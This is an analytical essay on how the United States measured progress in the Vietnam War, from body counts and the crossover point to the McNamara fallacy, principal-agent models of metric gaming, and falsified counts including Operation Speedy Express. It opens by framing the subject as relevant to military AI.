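# Body Counts, the McNamara Fallacy and the Measurement of Military AI

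## What the United States counted in Vietnam and why

During the Vietnam War, the United States tracked its progress by the numbers of enemy fighters killed, weapons captured and targets bombed, and by the share of the population living under government control. The best known of these figures was the body count, the reported number of enemy dead, which commanders used to judge the success of units and of the war. Soldiers and historians have argued ever since over whether such figures misled the people who collected them. Critics blame the McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, which means judging by what is easily counted and treating what is not counted as unimportant or nonexistent. Military artificial intelligence has revived the argument because programs that propose targets or guide drones also produce output that is easy to count, and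 armies may mistake that output for progress.

### A war without a front line

South Vietnam and the United States fought two connected enemies. The Viet Cong, as Americans called them, were fighters in a communist-led insurgency inside the South. The regular army of North Vietnam sent men and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. American marines landed at Da Nang in March 1965, and Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters under General William Westmoreland, ran the ground war that followed.

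In *Reconsidering American Strategy in Vietnam*, the historian Gregory Daddis (2024) traces Westmoreland's plans to a White House memorandum of March 1964, in which the Johnson administration set the political goal of a "stable and independent noncommunist government" in the South. Killing enemy soldiers could help achieve that goal but was not enough, because South Vietnam had to be able to survive after American troops went home. Westmoreland's plan had three phases. The first was to halt the losing trend by the end of 1965, the second was to take the offensive and resume work in the countryside, and the third was to destroy what remained of the insurgency while helping Saigon keep order and protect its borders.

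Nobody could see progress towards such a goal as a newspaper reader in 1944 could see the front move towards Germany. American troops could inflict heavy losses on a Viet Cong unit, but *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) points out that the survivors had only to wait for the Americans to leave. Conditions also differed by province. People in the southern Mekong Delta mostly faced local insurgents, while marines in the northern provinces fought regular regiments as well, so headquarters could infer little about one place from a good month in another. More generally, *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) explains that political leaders cannot directly observe a goal such as the stabilisation of a failed state, so they track benchmarks that they can observe. A metric, in this sense, is a number that stands for progress towards a goal that nobody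 can measure directly.

In the Second World War, McNamara served in the Army Air Forces' statistical control organisation, which gathered reports from around the world to show commanders how American airpower was doing and where it fell short. McNamara and VanDeMark (1995) recall in *In Retrospect* that its guiding principle was that data, used intelligently, could help win the war. McNamara took this approach to the Ford Motor Company, where he had been president for five weeks when he left for the Pentagon. His rule was to set an objective, make a plan and monitor it, then revise the plan or change the objective if the plan was failing. He insisted on applying this rule in Vietnam although he knew that South Vietnamese reports had been poor from the start, sometimes through deceit or optimism and sometimes because progress was hard to gauge.

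### Two families of numbers

MACV pursued attrition and pacification at the same time, and each produced its own figures. Attrition meant destroying enemy forces faster than the enemy could replace them. Pacification meant bringing the rural population under the South Vietnamese government's protection and authority.

Because the strategy was attrition, officials needed figures on damage. According to *The War in Numbers*, in the early 1960s they gave most weight to the ratio of men lost by each side and the ratio of weapons captured by each side. The weapons ratio was more reliable, presumably because soldiers could carry captured rifles back to base and count them there. After 1965, officials tracked more measures. McNamara and VanDeMark list targets destroyed in North Vietnam, traffic down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, captives, weapons seized and the enemy body count.

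Measuring pacification required figures on people and places. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *1966 Honolulu Conference* records that President Johnson urged more effort at the conference, in early 1966, on what some called the "other war" of pacification and reform. A year later Maxwell Taylor, a former ambassador to Saigon, sent Johnson a progress report (State Department Office of the Historian, 1967). Taylor passed on an estimate that the South Vietnamese government securely controlled 59 percent of the population, up from 54 percent a year earlier. He also reported that the teams of government workers in the villages, each with 59 members, were due to total about 50,000 people by the end of the year, against a requirement of 80,000. He warned that this kind of development "eludes precise measurements" against short-term goals. The computerised Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated the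 security and development of individual hamlets, began operating that year.

By Askonas's count, MACV collected more than 180 metrics, and mainframe computers in Saigon processed them day and night. He complains that there were too many and that, without a more definite strategy, nobody could say which deserved priority.

Daddis rejects the popular account of the war in which Westmoreland chased body counts and neglected everything else. Westmoreland said publicly that nobody could separate the war into political and military parts, and he wrote that the insurgency had to be defeated "among the people in the hamlets and towns". He also could not ignore the big battles, because MACV estimated that at least 48,400 soldiers had come down from the North in 1966 alone. Daddis is persuasive about what headquarters intended, but he draws here mostly on plans, messages and speeches, which are weaker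 evidence of what battalions in the field did from day to day.

### The crossover point

The body count had a special job among these figures, because a strategy of attrition needs some way of telling when it has begun to work. Westmoreland's test was the crossover point, the moment at which an enemy's losses exceed its replacements. Over any given period, MACV would have reached it if

killed + captured + deserted > recruits + infiltrators

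where the recruits are men who joined in the South and the infiltrators are men who came from the North. MACV's intelligence staff also put the seriously wounded on the left-hand side.

A body count supplies one term of this inequality. Suppose that it is perfectly accurate, and take three invented months:

| Month | Killed | Captured and deserted | Recruits and infiltrators | Change in enemy strength |
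|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | −1,500 |
| B | 5,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | +2,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | +1,500 |

The Americans kill the same number in months A and B, but the enemy force shrinks in A and grows in B, so an officer who knew only the body count could not tell whether the enemy was growing or shrinking. In month C, the enemy gets as many replacements as in month A, but its commanders avoid battle and its force grows again. The crossover in month A was real, but it lasted only as long as the enemy chose to fight at that rate.

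Taylor reported that MACV's intelligence staff put the enemy's permanent losses at about 96,000 for 1966 and forecast 110,000 for 1967. The staff also expected the enemy to gain 7,000 infiltrators and 7,500 recruits a month, or 174,000 over the year. By that forecast, the enemy would lose more men than in 1966 and still end 1967 about 64,000 stronger.

Taylor thought this forecast too gloomy, and one of his reasons shows how much it depended on assumptions. The staff assumed 1.2 seriously wounded for every man killed. The South Vietnamese army's ratio was about 2.2, which Taylor considered reasonable for the enemy too. If we assume for simplicity that all 110,000 forecast losses were dead or seriously wounded, the lower ratio implies 50,000 dead. With the same number of dead, the higher ratio gives 160,000 losses and cuts the enemy's net gain from 64,000 to 14,000. The staff replied that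 many of the badly wounded soon died near the battlefield and were already counted among the dead.

Estimates of enemy replacements were no more certain. In a 1966 intelligence estimate, *NIE 14.3 66*, American analysts judged that the Viet Cong could recruit and train 7,000 to 10,000 men a month, and that between 55,000 and 75,000 men would probably infiltrate that year. Together, these ranges give a total of 139,000 to 195,000 replacements for the year. The difference of 56,000 men is more than half of the 96,000 losses that MACV estimated for the year.

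When Westmoreland argued for reinforcements in April 1967, President Johnson asked him, according to *Crossover Points*, "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?" That spring Westmoreland concluded that the crossover point had arrived. The CIA's analysts disagreed, reporting on 23 May that the communists were still expanding their main forces and could probably sustain their strength for another year. McNamara and VanDeMark judge that the CIA was right. They add that neither answer would have been much comfort, because the enemy largely controlled its own casualties by choosing where, when and how long to fight. Askonas agrees, and thinks the Americans also badly underestimated the losses the enemy would accept.

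Late in 1967 Westmoreland told journalists that the enemy was "certainly losing". In January 1968 some 70,000 communist troops attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. Measured by body count, the offensive was an American success. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, the attackers suffered devastating casualties, but Johnson lost credibility with many Americans.

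### McNamara's defence and Yankelovich's fallacy

In his memoir, McNamara defended the body count against critics who took it as proof that he was obsessed with numbers. He wrote that nobody can quantify honor or beauty, "but things you can count, you ought to count", and that these include loss of life in a war of attrition. He said the purpose was to find out how to win at the least risk to American troops.

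A government that has chosen attrition cannot learn that it is failing without counting enemy losses, and counting did help make McNamara more pessimistic. In October 1966 he told Johnson that the enemy must be losing more than 60,000 men a year, that it could apparently more than replace them, and that its morale showed no sign of breaking. He considered morale even though it was not on his list of measured variables.

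A much repeated story from early 1962 makes McNamara look worse. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, reportedly told him that his list of measures lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it and said sarcastically that Lansdale could not measure it. The 1966 report deserves more weight because it was written at the time, while the story is second-hand. The two need not conflict, since more than four years of disappointing news separated them.

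The phrase "McNamara fallacy" comes from the social scientist Daniel Yankelovich, who used it in October 1971 in a speech to a marketing conference in New York, "The New Odds". Later writers often credit the passage to a 1972 work called "Corporate Priorities", as the blog post *Measurement Madness* (2017) does, but the speech is earlier. Yankelovich described a descent in four steps:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is fine as far as it goes.
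2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. This is artificial and misleading.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not important. This is blindness.
4. Say that what is hard to measure does not exist. This is suicide.

One of Yankelovich's examples came from Ford. Jono writes in *The McNamara Fallacy* that Yankelovich had brought the company research on small cars, and the people assessing it discarded the findings about what such cars meant to their buyers and kept the less significant demographic figures. Yankelovich called McNamara himself "a brilliant and dedicated man".

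McNamara's defence covers the first step, counting what can be counted, to which Yankelovich had no objection. McNamara and his critics disagree about whether officials then discounted the rest. Taylor, at least, did not. He told Johnson that progress was easier to identify in the "big war" than in most other areas, but he still described pacification as the weak sector of the American effort. The enemy's resolve is a harder case. *The Vietnam War in Retrospect*, a Jerusalem Strategic Tribune review of recent books on the war, describes the communists' will to fight on despite enormous losses as the most important factor of all, and one that nobody could translate into numbers. Officials knew about this resolve, but the crossover calculation did not include it, even though it governed several of the figures that were included.

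### Three faults in a number

Military analysts distinguish two kinds of metric. A measure of performance describes what a force or tool did, such as strikes flown or targets proposed. A measure of effectiveness is meant to show whether those actions brought the goal closer. Blanken and Lepore, who formalize this distinction, add that the two are not fully separable, since what a force does also affects whether it succeeds. The body count was used as both. Company commanders used it to record a day's work, while MACV treated it as evidence about the crossover point and therefore about the war.

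That double use invites the trouble that Goodhart's law describes. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once organisations reward people for it. Askonas imagines MACV collecting the body count in total secrecy, and argues that it would then have remained a useful measure of progress. In practice, the officers who supplied the figures knew that their superiors judged them by those figures. Such officers can resort to metric gaming, which means raising the reported number without advancing the goal it stands for. Some will report falsely. Others may never file a false report but will change what they do, for example by hunting enemy units when guarding a village would do more for the war.

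Complaints about the body count often combine three different faults. The number can be false, for example if a patrol kills four men and reports ten. It can be accurate but measure the wrong thing, for example if the patrol reports the four deaths but the district is no closer to accepting Saigon's authority. It can also change behaviour, for example if the patrol goes out because its commander needs bodies, and nobody guards the village. MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* uses Vietnam to warn that data can be poor, biased or misused, and can fail to capture what they are meant to measure. That warning covers the first two faults but not the effect on behaviour.

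Each fault needs its own remedy. Inspectors can catch a false count, but they cannot correct an accurate count of the wrong thing. They may even increase the count's influence on behaviour, since officers have more reason to chase a figure that their superiors trust. Some faults are also harder to prove than others. A historian with access to the other side's records can check a body count years later, but showing that the count redirected troops requires knowing what they would have done without it.

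## How a measure can inform commanders and misdirect troops

Even an accurate body count could have damaged the American effort if it drew soldiers away from the villages they were supposed to protect. Blanken and Lepore built a mathematical model of that danger in a 2012 manuscript and published a version in the journal *Defence and Peace Economics* in 2015. They start from the observation that leaders use a metric both to learn how the war is going and, whether they mean to or not, to show their troops what they will reward. A metric can serve one purpose perfectly and the other very badly. Blanken and Lepore thought that critics of the war in Afghanistan, who were then asking for better information, had almost entirely overlooked incentives.

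### A force that its leaders cannot watch

Economists use principal-agent models to study situations in which one party, the principal, depends on work by another, the agent, that it cannot fully observe. Here the principal is the president with his senior advisers, and the agent is the armed forces fighting the war, treated as a single decision-maker.

True success is v(a, ω), where a is what the force does and ω (omega) is the state of the war, such as the enemy's strength. The force can see ω before it acts. Its leaders cannot see the state of the war, the force's actions or their true success. They see only the metric p(a, ω), which also depends on a and ω, but not necessarily in the same way.

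Blanken and Lepore think laziness is the wrong worry about professional soldiers, although most models of this kind assume that agents will be lazy if they can get away with it. In Blanken and Lepore's model, the force always uses all of its fixed stock of resources and decides only how to divide them among activities. A tiny reward, such as a medal or a slightly better chance of promotion, is then enough to steer a force that has no other motive.

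The model allows for two types of force. One pursues success, v, whatever its leaders measure. To do this, it must understand what success requires and have its own reasons for wanting it. The other pursues the measure, p. It may care only about rewards, or it may consist of dedicated people who cannot tell which of their actions bring success closer and so rely on what headquarters counts. Leaders may not know which type they command.

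In this framework, a metric is informative if it rises and falls with success as the state of the war changes, and it gives good incentives if it does so as the force changes its actions.

### Two metrics for the same enemy

Blanken and Lepore illustrate the difference with an enemy that is either weak or strong. A direct attack works best against a weak enemy and an indirect attack against a strong one. (The manuscript's formula for true value appears to list the action before the state, but its explanation makes sense only if the state comes first, as it does here.)

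| Enemy | Action | True value | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct attack | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | Indirect attack | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | Direct attack | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong | Indirect attack | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under Metric 1, the force scores a point for the right attack and nothing for the wrong one. A force that cares only about its score will attack directly when the enemy is weak and indirectly when the enemy is strong, which is what its leaders want. But the leaders will see a score of 1 in both cases, so they cannot tell whether the war is going very well (20) or not so well (2).

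Under Metric 2, the same force chooses an indirect attack against a weak enemy, for 1 point instead of 0, and a direct attack against a strong enemy, for 2 points instead of 1. Both choices are mistakes. Leaders who know how their force behaves can still work out the exact state of the war, because the force will score 1 against a weak enemy and 2 against a strong one. Leaders who assume that a higher score is better will conclude the opposite of the truth, since the metric is highest where the true value is 0.

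If the enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, a force that maximizes its score achieves 11 on average under Metric 1 and 2.5 under Metric 2. Leaders who choose Metric 2 therefore give up an average of 8.5 in exchange for information. The trade is worthwhile only if the information lets them make a much better decision later, such as whether to send reinforcements.

Metric 1 would be hard to build, because somebody would have to know how strong the enemy was to score an attack as right or wrong, and that person could just tell headquarters. The example proves that how much a measure tells commanders can be completely unrelated to how well it guides troops, but armies may seldom have to choose so starkly between the two.

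### Too much information and too much hope

In the full model, leaders choose how informative their metric should be, x, and how good its incentives should be, y. Increasing either takes resources, and each extra unit takes more as the total, x + y, grows. Information is worth the same with either type of force because it helps leaders plan the rest of the war. Good incentives are worth nothing if the force would pursue success anyway, so leaders who see a probability q of this multiply the value of incentives by 1 − q.

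The first of the paper's two propositions concerns a force that is really chasing the metric. Leaders who are unsure of this will invest more in information and less in incentives than leaders who know it. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that another unit of information is worth 10 − x, that another unit of good incentives is worth 10 − y if the force chases its score, and that another unit of either costs x + y. Leaders go on buying each until its value to them equals its cost:

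10 − x = x + y

(1 − q)(10 − y) = x + y

| Leaders' probability that the force pursues success (q) | Information (x) | Incentives (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 0 |

As leaders grow more trusting, they spend less on incentives. Incentives and information are assumed to draw on the same budget, so this cut makes the next unit of information cheaper, and leaders buy more of it. If the budgets were separate, trusting leaders would still spend less on incentives but would not buy more information.

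According to the other proposition, leaders who think their force might be pursuing success will be too optimistic if it is really pursuing the metric. Suppose headquarters receives an accurate report of 100 enemy dead. A force trying to win over the population would have killed that many only incidentally, perhaps because the enemy was collapsing, while a force trying to raise the count could have reached 100 in much worse conditions by seeking out every fight it could. Leaders who cannot tell which kind of force they command average over both possibilities, so if theirs is chasing the count, they think the war is going better than it is.

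The proof holds only if, for any given action, the circumstances that raise the metric also raise true success. Metric 2 does not meet this condition, because a direct attack scores higher against a strong enemy but achieves less. The body count may not meet it either. The same patrol will usually kill more men in a district full of enemy soldiers than in one they have left, and the count rose in the Tet Offensive because the enemy was strong enough to attack on a large scale. Where a high count can be a sign of enemy strength, the proposition no longer guarantees optimism. American leaders may still have been too optimistic, but a simpler explanation would be that they took a rising count as good news without asking what had raised it.

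### Serving until victory and serving for a year

Blanken and Lepore illustrate their two types of force with two wars. In their account, American forces in the Second World War pursued success itself. The US Army grew from about 269,000 to nearly 8.3 million, and most of its soldiers were draftees who had to serve until the war ended, so they had a reason to want victory. Their commanders also knew what victory required, because the army's schools had taught between the world wars that it came from overwhelming power and hard fighting. Washington could therefore ignore incentives and choose the most informative metrics.

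In Vietnam, soldiers served for one year and career officers wanted citations and promotions. Washington had set political goals without making clear how force would help reach them. Blanken and Lepore argue that the army fell back on firepower and the body count, that Washington did not realise what its forces were pursuing, and that official optimism followed.

The point about length of service comes from *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated version of a 1975 article on management. Kerr argued that soldiers in the Second World War could go home only when their side had won, so even a selfish man had reason to obey orders. A soldier in Vietnam went home when his tour ended, whether or not the army was winning. He also risked little by refusing to fight, since his superiors were more likely to assume a mutineer was tired and send him for rest than to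 punish him.

Some wartime evidence supports the first half of this comparison. *Stouffer Research Scientists Study G.I. Fears*, a 1949 Harvard Crimson article about surveys of American troops, reported that the most common reason men gave for fighting on was to get the war over with. But a purely selfish soldier who wanted the war to end would still have left the fighting to others in either war, because his own obedience would hardly change the date of victory and could get him killed. Loyalty is probably why men fought anyway, since the next most important motive in the surveys was to help the other men. Kerr asked readers to permit "some oversimplification" and gave no data on either war.

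A bigger difficulty in applying Kerr's argument to the body count is that he was trying to explain why soldiers disobeyed orders. A soldier who wants only to survive until his flight home will avoid the enemy. Soldiers in Vietnam called this "search and evade", and it would have left their commanders with fewer bodies to report. Blanken and Lepore have to rely on the ambitions of career officers to explain why units tried to raise the count. They say in a footnote that their model sets aside the ordinary soldier's wish to survive.

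Askonas better explains the link between short tours and the body count. Army officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months. Rural construction and political work take much longer to show results, and enemy dead were the one figure a commander could reliably raise before his superiors evaluated him. On this account, the problem was the length of officers' commands, and longer tours for ordinary soldiers would not have solved it.

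Rotation may also have mattered less than Kerr supposed. CSBA (2004), a defence think tank in Washington, found that the link between stable unit membership and military effectiveness was less clear than often claimed. Although their members kept changing, American units fought well in the Second World War, and in Korea and Vietnam until other factors damaged morale. This is evidence against blaming rotation alone for the disobedience Kerr described. It has less bearing on the body count, because a unit can fight well while pursuing the wrong objective.

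### Two wars with many differences

Blanken and Lepore's two cases, the Second World War and Vietnam, illustrate their model but do not test it. The wars differed in how long soldiers served, but also in the kind of enemy, the political goal and how well anyone understood the way to reach it. Any of these differences might explain why measurement went worse in Vietnam, and two cases are too few to separate them. Blanken and Lepore also infer each force's type partly from its behaviour, then use the type to explain that behaviour.

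Their evidence from the Second World War fits a force devoted to victory, but it fits equally well a force that chased a high score under a metric that happened to suit the goal. They present two generals as model commanders for that war: George Patton, who told his troops to inflict as much death and destruction as possible in the least time, and Curtis LeMay, who was responsible for the firebombing of 63 Japanese cities, which killed half a million civilians. But a general who wanted to win and one who wanted a high score for destruction would have done much the same things in that war. Washington could safely ignore incentives if the troops were devoted to victory, but if they were chasing a score, incentives mattered a great deal and Washington was lucky that the metric suited the goal.

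Korea would make a useful third case. Blanken and Lepore say McNamara originated the body count, but History News Network dates it to the later years of the Korean War, a bloody stalemate in which neither side was taking much territory. A historian could ask whether the count had the same effects on an army that faced its enemy across a front.

The model also assumes a single decision-maker in Washington who wants to know the truth, but officials disagreed about how the war was going, as their dispute over the crossover point shows. In *Substitute for Victory*, Larsen argues that politicians have used performance figures to show the press and the public that a war is going well, and that military commands have used them partly to evade political interference. If this is right about Vietnam, some of the official optimism was meant to persuade the press and the public, and leaders might have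 sounded just as hopeful even if they had known exactly what kind of force they commanded.

### False reports and neglected tasks

Blanken and Lepore assume that a metric depends only on what the force did and on the state of the war. Their model leaves out false reports, and it also leaves out rivalry between officers because it treats the whole force as a single actor.

Campbell's law, named after the American social psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The law covers false reports as well as changes in behaviour, so it goes further than Goodhart's law, which concerns only the loss of a useful measure. Campbell used the body count as one of his examples. He believed that officials had introduced it as a more cautious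 and checkable replacement for inflated estimates of enemy losses, but it also changed incentives. He admitted that most of his evidence for the law was anecdotal.

The evidence about rivalry is better. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of more than 5,000 German fighter pilots in the Second World War to examine what happened when the armed forces' daily bulletin praised one of them by name. After the announcement, pilots who had once flown in his squadron shot down 1.4 aircraft a month, up from their usual 0.7, and their death rate rose from 2.7 percent a month to over 4.1 percent. The researchers found no such reaction among the former comrades of equally successful pilots whom the bulletin had not mentioned.

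These results support Blanken and Lepore's assumption that a reward can cost almost nothing and still influence how men fight. They do not fit the assumption that a force always makes its maximum effort, because the pilots flew more missions and took more risks after a rival's success. They also show that men could compete fiercely for a score in a war that soldiers expected to fight to the end. However, these pilots were German, and Blanken and Lepore were writing about Americans.

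Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers who divide their attention among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and the school may do better to pay a fixed salary. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time. A battalion in Vietnam could not search the jungle and guard a village with the same men on the same day. By this reasoning, MACV should have given body counts less weight when judging officers, even if every count had been accurate.

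Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, applies similar reasoning to manipulation. Suppose that an officer's measured output is e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is real work and e₂ is manipulation, but his superiors value only e₁. A stronger reward increases both. For simplicity, assume that each kind of effort costs him half its square. With a reward of α per unit of measured output, he will do α units of real work and α units of manipulation. The real work is worth α and the total effort costs α², so the net gain is α − α², which is greatest when α is one half. When α is 1, the reward equals the full value of real work, but the net gain is zero because the cost of manipulation cancels the gain from real work.

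Weaker rewards would not help in Blanken and Lepore's model, because a force with no other motive follows a weak reward as closely as a strong one. Its leaders can only look for a better metric. Blanken and Lepore recommend measures that respond to the force's choices in the same way as the political goal does, across as many states of the war as possible. But Kerr accepts that some soldiers will be patriotic without any formal reward, and an army with enough of them could do better by weakening the rewards for body counts.

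Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. MACV could have judged the battalions that hunted enemy regiments by enemy losses and ignored those losses when judging units that guarded villages. Even then, a battalion trying to inflict more losses could have wrecked a village that another unit was trying to protect. McNamara later wrote that the firepower used in the attrition strategy killed more and more civilians and so undermined pacification.

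## What records and testimony show about the body count

A body count usually began with an infantry platoon searching the ground after a fight. The platoon leader radioed a number to his company commander, and officers at battalion, brigade and division added it to others on its way to Saigon. Few of these officers saw any bodies. According to *The War in Numbers*, MACV then increased the count by assuming that for every 100 known dead, another 28 men were wounded so badly that they would die after leaving the battlefield or never fight again. By 1967 it had raised this figure to 35, so if a platoon invented 100 dead, MACV would record 135 enemy losses. (The ratio of 1.2 that Taylor disputed covered all the seriously wounded.)

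### How false numbers entered

Some of the most detailed accounts of counting bodies in the field come from Vietnam Veterans Against the War's *Winter Soldier Investigation* (1971), three days of public testimony in Detroit. Lenix, a veteran of the 9th Infantry Division, described an ambush in which twelve Americans died. Aircraft and artillery pounded the area all night, and when his company swept it the next day he saw no enemy bodies. The newspaper then reported a body count of 101. On other occasions, he said, soldiers who had met nobody fired their rifles into the countryside so that the officer on the radio would hear shooting, and then reported six dead.

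An antiwar group organised the hearings, and its witnesses were not a representative sample of soldiers. Some of their comparisons are also weak. A veteran named Moore said he had seen about 35 enemy dead in combat, while his battalion reported 1,200 over seven months, but one man could not have seen everybody his battalion killed. The moderator's comparison is better because it concerns only his own platoon, which he said had killed perhaps five men in a year and reported close to 100.

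Officers with no connection to the antiwar movement told similar stories. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled superiors radioing after a battle to ask for his body count. When he said he did not know, they told him to make one up, and he would eventually say 250 so that they would stop asking. Junior officers interviewed for a 1970 Army study of military professionalism described quotas and orders to go out and recount until the number was high enough.

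Artillery and aircraft made counting harder because they killed people in places that American troops might never visit. Askonas writes that these weapons accounted for the largest share of the reported dead, and that assessments of their effects were more controlled and conservative than small patrols' counts. *The War in Numbers* disagrees, noting that troops could seldom inspect the target areas afterwards. The Detroit testimony supports the second view. Moore had called artillery onto a tree line after a sniper fired at him, then reported three dead without looking. Another veteran, Lytle, said that when soldiers using a night scope saw perhaps ten people moving, they would fire, wait until nothing moved and report ten dead. Staff officers may have been stricter about large bombing raids, but these men were not in a position to know.

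Askonas also mentions double counting, but he does not estimate how common it was. It can happen even when every report is honest. If a helicopter crew reports the men it shot and an infantry company later reports the same bodies, headquarters will count them twice unless someone compares the reports.

The body count included civilians partly because soldiers often could not tell a farmer from a guerrilla. In free-fire zones, where commanders assumed that everyone there was an enemy, official reports did not separate civilians from guerrillas. The former marine officer Philip Caputo remembered a rule of thumb that anybody dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong.

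Some soldiers knowingly reported civilians as enemy dead. In 1969 Sergeant Roy Bumgarner shot two teenage duck herders and a man irrigating a rice paddy, had a grenade set off by their heads, put weapons around the bodies and reported three enemy dead. The journalist Deborah Nelson heard that he was taking part in a body-count competition at the time. She writes that a court martial convicted him but only fined him $582 and reduced his rank. Analysts often used captured weapons to check body counts, but a soldier who planted weapons could falsify that figure too.

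### What a high count was worth

Officers on short command tours had few results besides the body count to show their superiors. Moore told the Detroit hearings that colonels in the 9th Division competed with one another because their efficiency reports depended on the count. *Douglas Kinnard, Army Brigadier General and Professor, Dies at 91* (2013) retells a conversation about this pressure, in which a colonel remarked that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find and a general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't."

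Enlisted men were offered smaller rewards. One veteran's unit offered a bottle of liquor for the first kill after a quiet spell. Another veteran, Shepard, produced a battalion order dated 28 June 1969 awarding a "Sat Cong" ("Kill Cong") badge to anyone who personally killed a Viet Cong. A man with enough badges could get leave. Shepard said some men cut off an ear as proof of a kill, although he had never seen anyone hand one in. His account of the badge is better supported than most of the Detroit testimony because he had the written order, but he thought the scheme was probably confined to his unit. The badges cost 11 cents each, close to the almost costless reward in Blanken and Lepore's model.

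Not every commander passed the pressure on. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he did not know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". If the pressure varied this much between divisions, their counts were not comparable.

Officers could also improve their numbers without falsifying them. In 1964 American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began judging coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. According to *The War in Numbers*, a Vietnamese officer who commanded those patrols recalled that crews then concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and neglected places where they were more likely to find the enemy.

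### Kinnard's survey of generals

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a 60-item questionnaire in 1974 to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He published the results in *The War Managers* in 1977. Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, reports that 64 percent of the generals, or about 111, completed the questionnaire. Of these, 61 percent said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent considered the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American or allied death, a misleading way to estimate progress.

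Kinnard later told the Washington Post that 61 percent had called the count "grossly exaggerated". The milder wording is probably correct, since Jones takes it from a specific page of the book. One of the generals used the stronger phrase in a written comment, and Kinnard may have confused the two.

About 68 generals, or 61 percent of the respondents, thought that their own side's reports were often inflated. Depending on how the generals who did not reply would have answered, the proportion among all 173 could be anywhere from 39 to 75 percent. Even the lower figure is a large minority of the Army's commanders in Vietnam.

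The generals had run the system and had reason to defend it, which makes their criticism more credible. Kinnard also promised them anonymity. Some explained why officers lied. One, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders filed false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning to avoid losing their commands. But "often inflated" does not specify by how much, and few of the generals had counted bodies themselves. They were also answering after American combat troops had gone home, when it was easier to condemn the count than in 1967. Their judgement on another subject was poor. The year before Saigon fell, 57 percent thought that the South Vietnamese army was adequate and had a better than even chance of holding out.

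### Operation Speedy Express

The 9th Infantry Division, which Major General Julian Ewell commanded from February 1968 to April 1969, was the American unit most notorious for its body count. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the division sent 8,000 infantrymen into the crowded Mekong Delta with 50 artillery pieces and 50 helicopters, and fighter-bombers flew 3,381 strikes in support. The Army reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons. It reported 242 American deaths, although other accounts give 267.

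*Pacification's Deadly Price* (Buckley, 1972) was the first to examine these figures at length. Buckley and his Newsweek colleague Alexander Shimkin interviewed villagers and American officials in Kien Hoa province, where much of the operation took place. An official with long experience in the delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the dead were civilians. During the operation, the hospital in Ben Tre, the provincial capital, treated 1,882 civilians for war wounds, 1,431 of them caused by American firepower and 451 by the Viet Cong. In March 1969, when the division claimed a record body count, American firepower accounted for 343 of the wounded and the Viet Cong for 25. The hospital's records show who was wounding civilians, but not how many dead civilians the division reported as Viet Cong.

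The Army's inspector general came to a similar view in 1972. His report, quoted in HistoryNet's *Praising 'Unparalled' Pioneers of Tactical Innovation*, found "a fairly solid case" that there had been several thousand civilian casualties. It gave a range of 5,000 to 7,000 but said that nobody could establish the precise number. The word "casualties" often includes the wounded, so the range may not be an estimate of deaths, though writers sometimes treat it as one. The report is still unusually strong evidence, because the Army had no interest in exaggerating.

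The accusations had first reached the Army's leaders two years earlier. In 2002 the journalist Nick Turse found three letters in the National Archives from a soldier who called himself the Concerned Sergeant, and he reported on them for Type Investigations. In the first, dated May 1970, the sergeant told Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, that commanders had demanded bodies so relentlessly that troops called artillery onto villages and shot farmers who ran from helicopters. He estimated that a brigade reported 1,200 to 1,500 dead a month. If only a tenth of these were murders, he wrote, there had been a My Lai every month for over a year. The tenth was his illustration. At My Lai, in March 1968, American soldiers killed more than 500 civilians. Army investigators apparently never interviewed the sergeant.

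Officers who had served in the division supported much of what he wrote. Robert Gard, who commanded its artillery, argued with Ewell about shelling a village and said he had never heard of any restriction on firing near villages. Edwin Deagle, the executive officer of a battalion, remembered a helicopter strike that killed about 145 civilians in a town after an inexperienced lieutenant gave imprecise instructions. William Taylor, then a major, was flying with Ewell's deputy, Colonel Ira Hunt, when their door gunner shot two people in a rice paddy. Taylor asked how Hunt knew they were Viet Cong. Hunt answered that they were wearing black pajamas, which Taylor had thought were ordinary working clothes. Gard and Taylor spoke to Turse almost 40 years later, but others had made similar complaints during the war. In 1970 an American adviser in the delta wrote in an official report that if 8 percent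 of an area's population was Viet Cong, about 8 percent of the people killed there by supporting aircraft and artillery were too.

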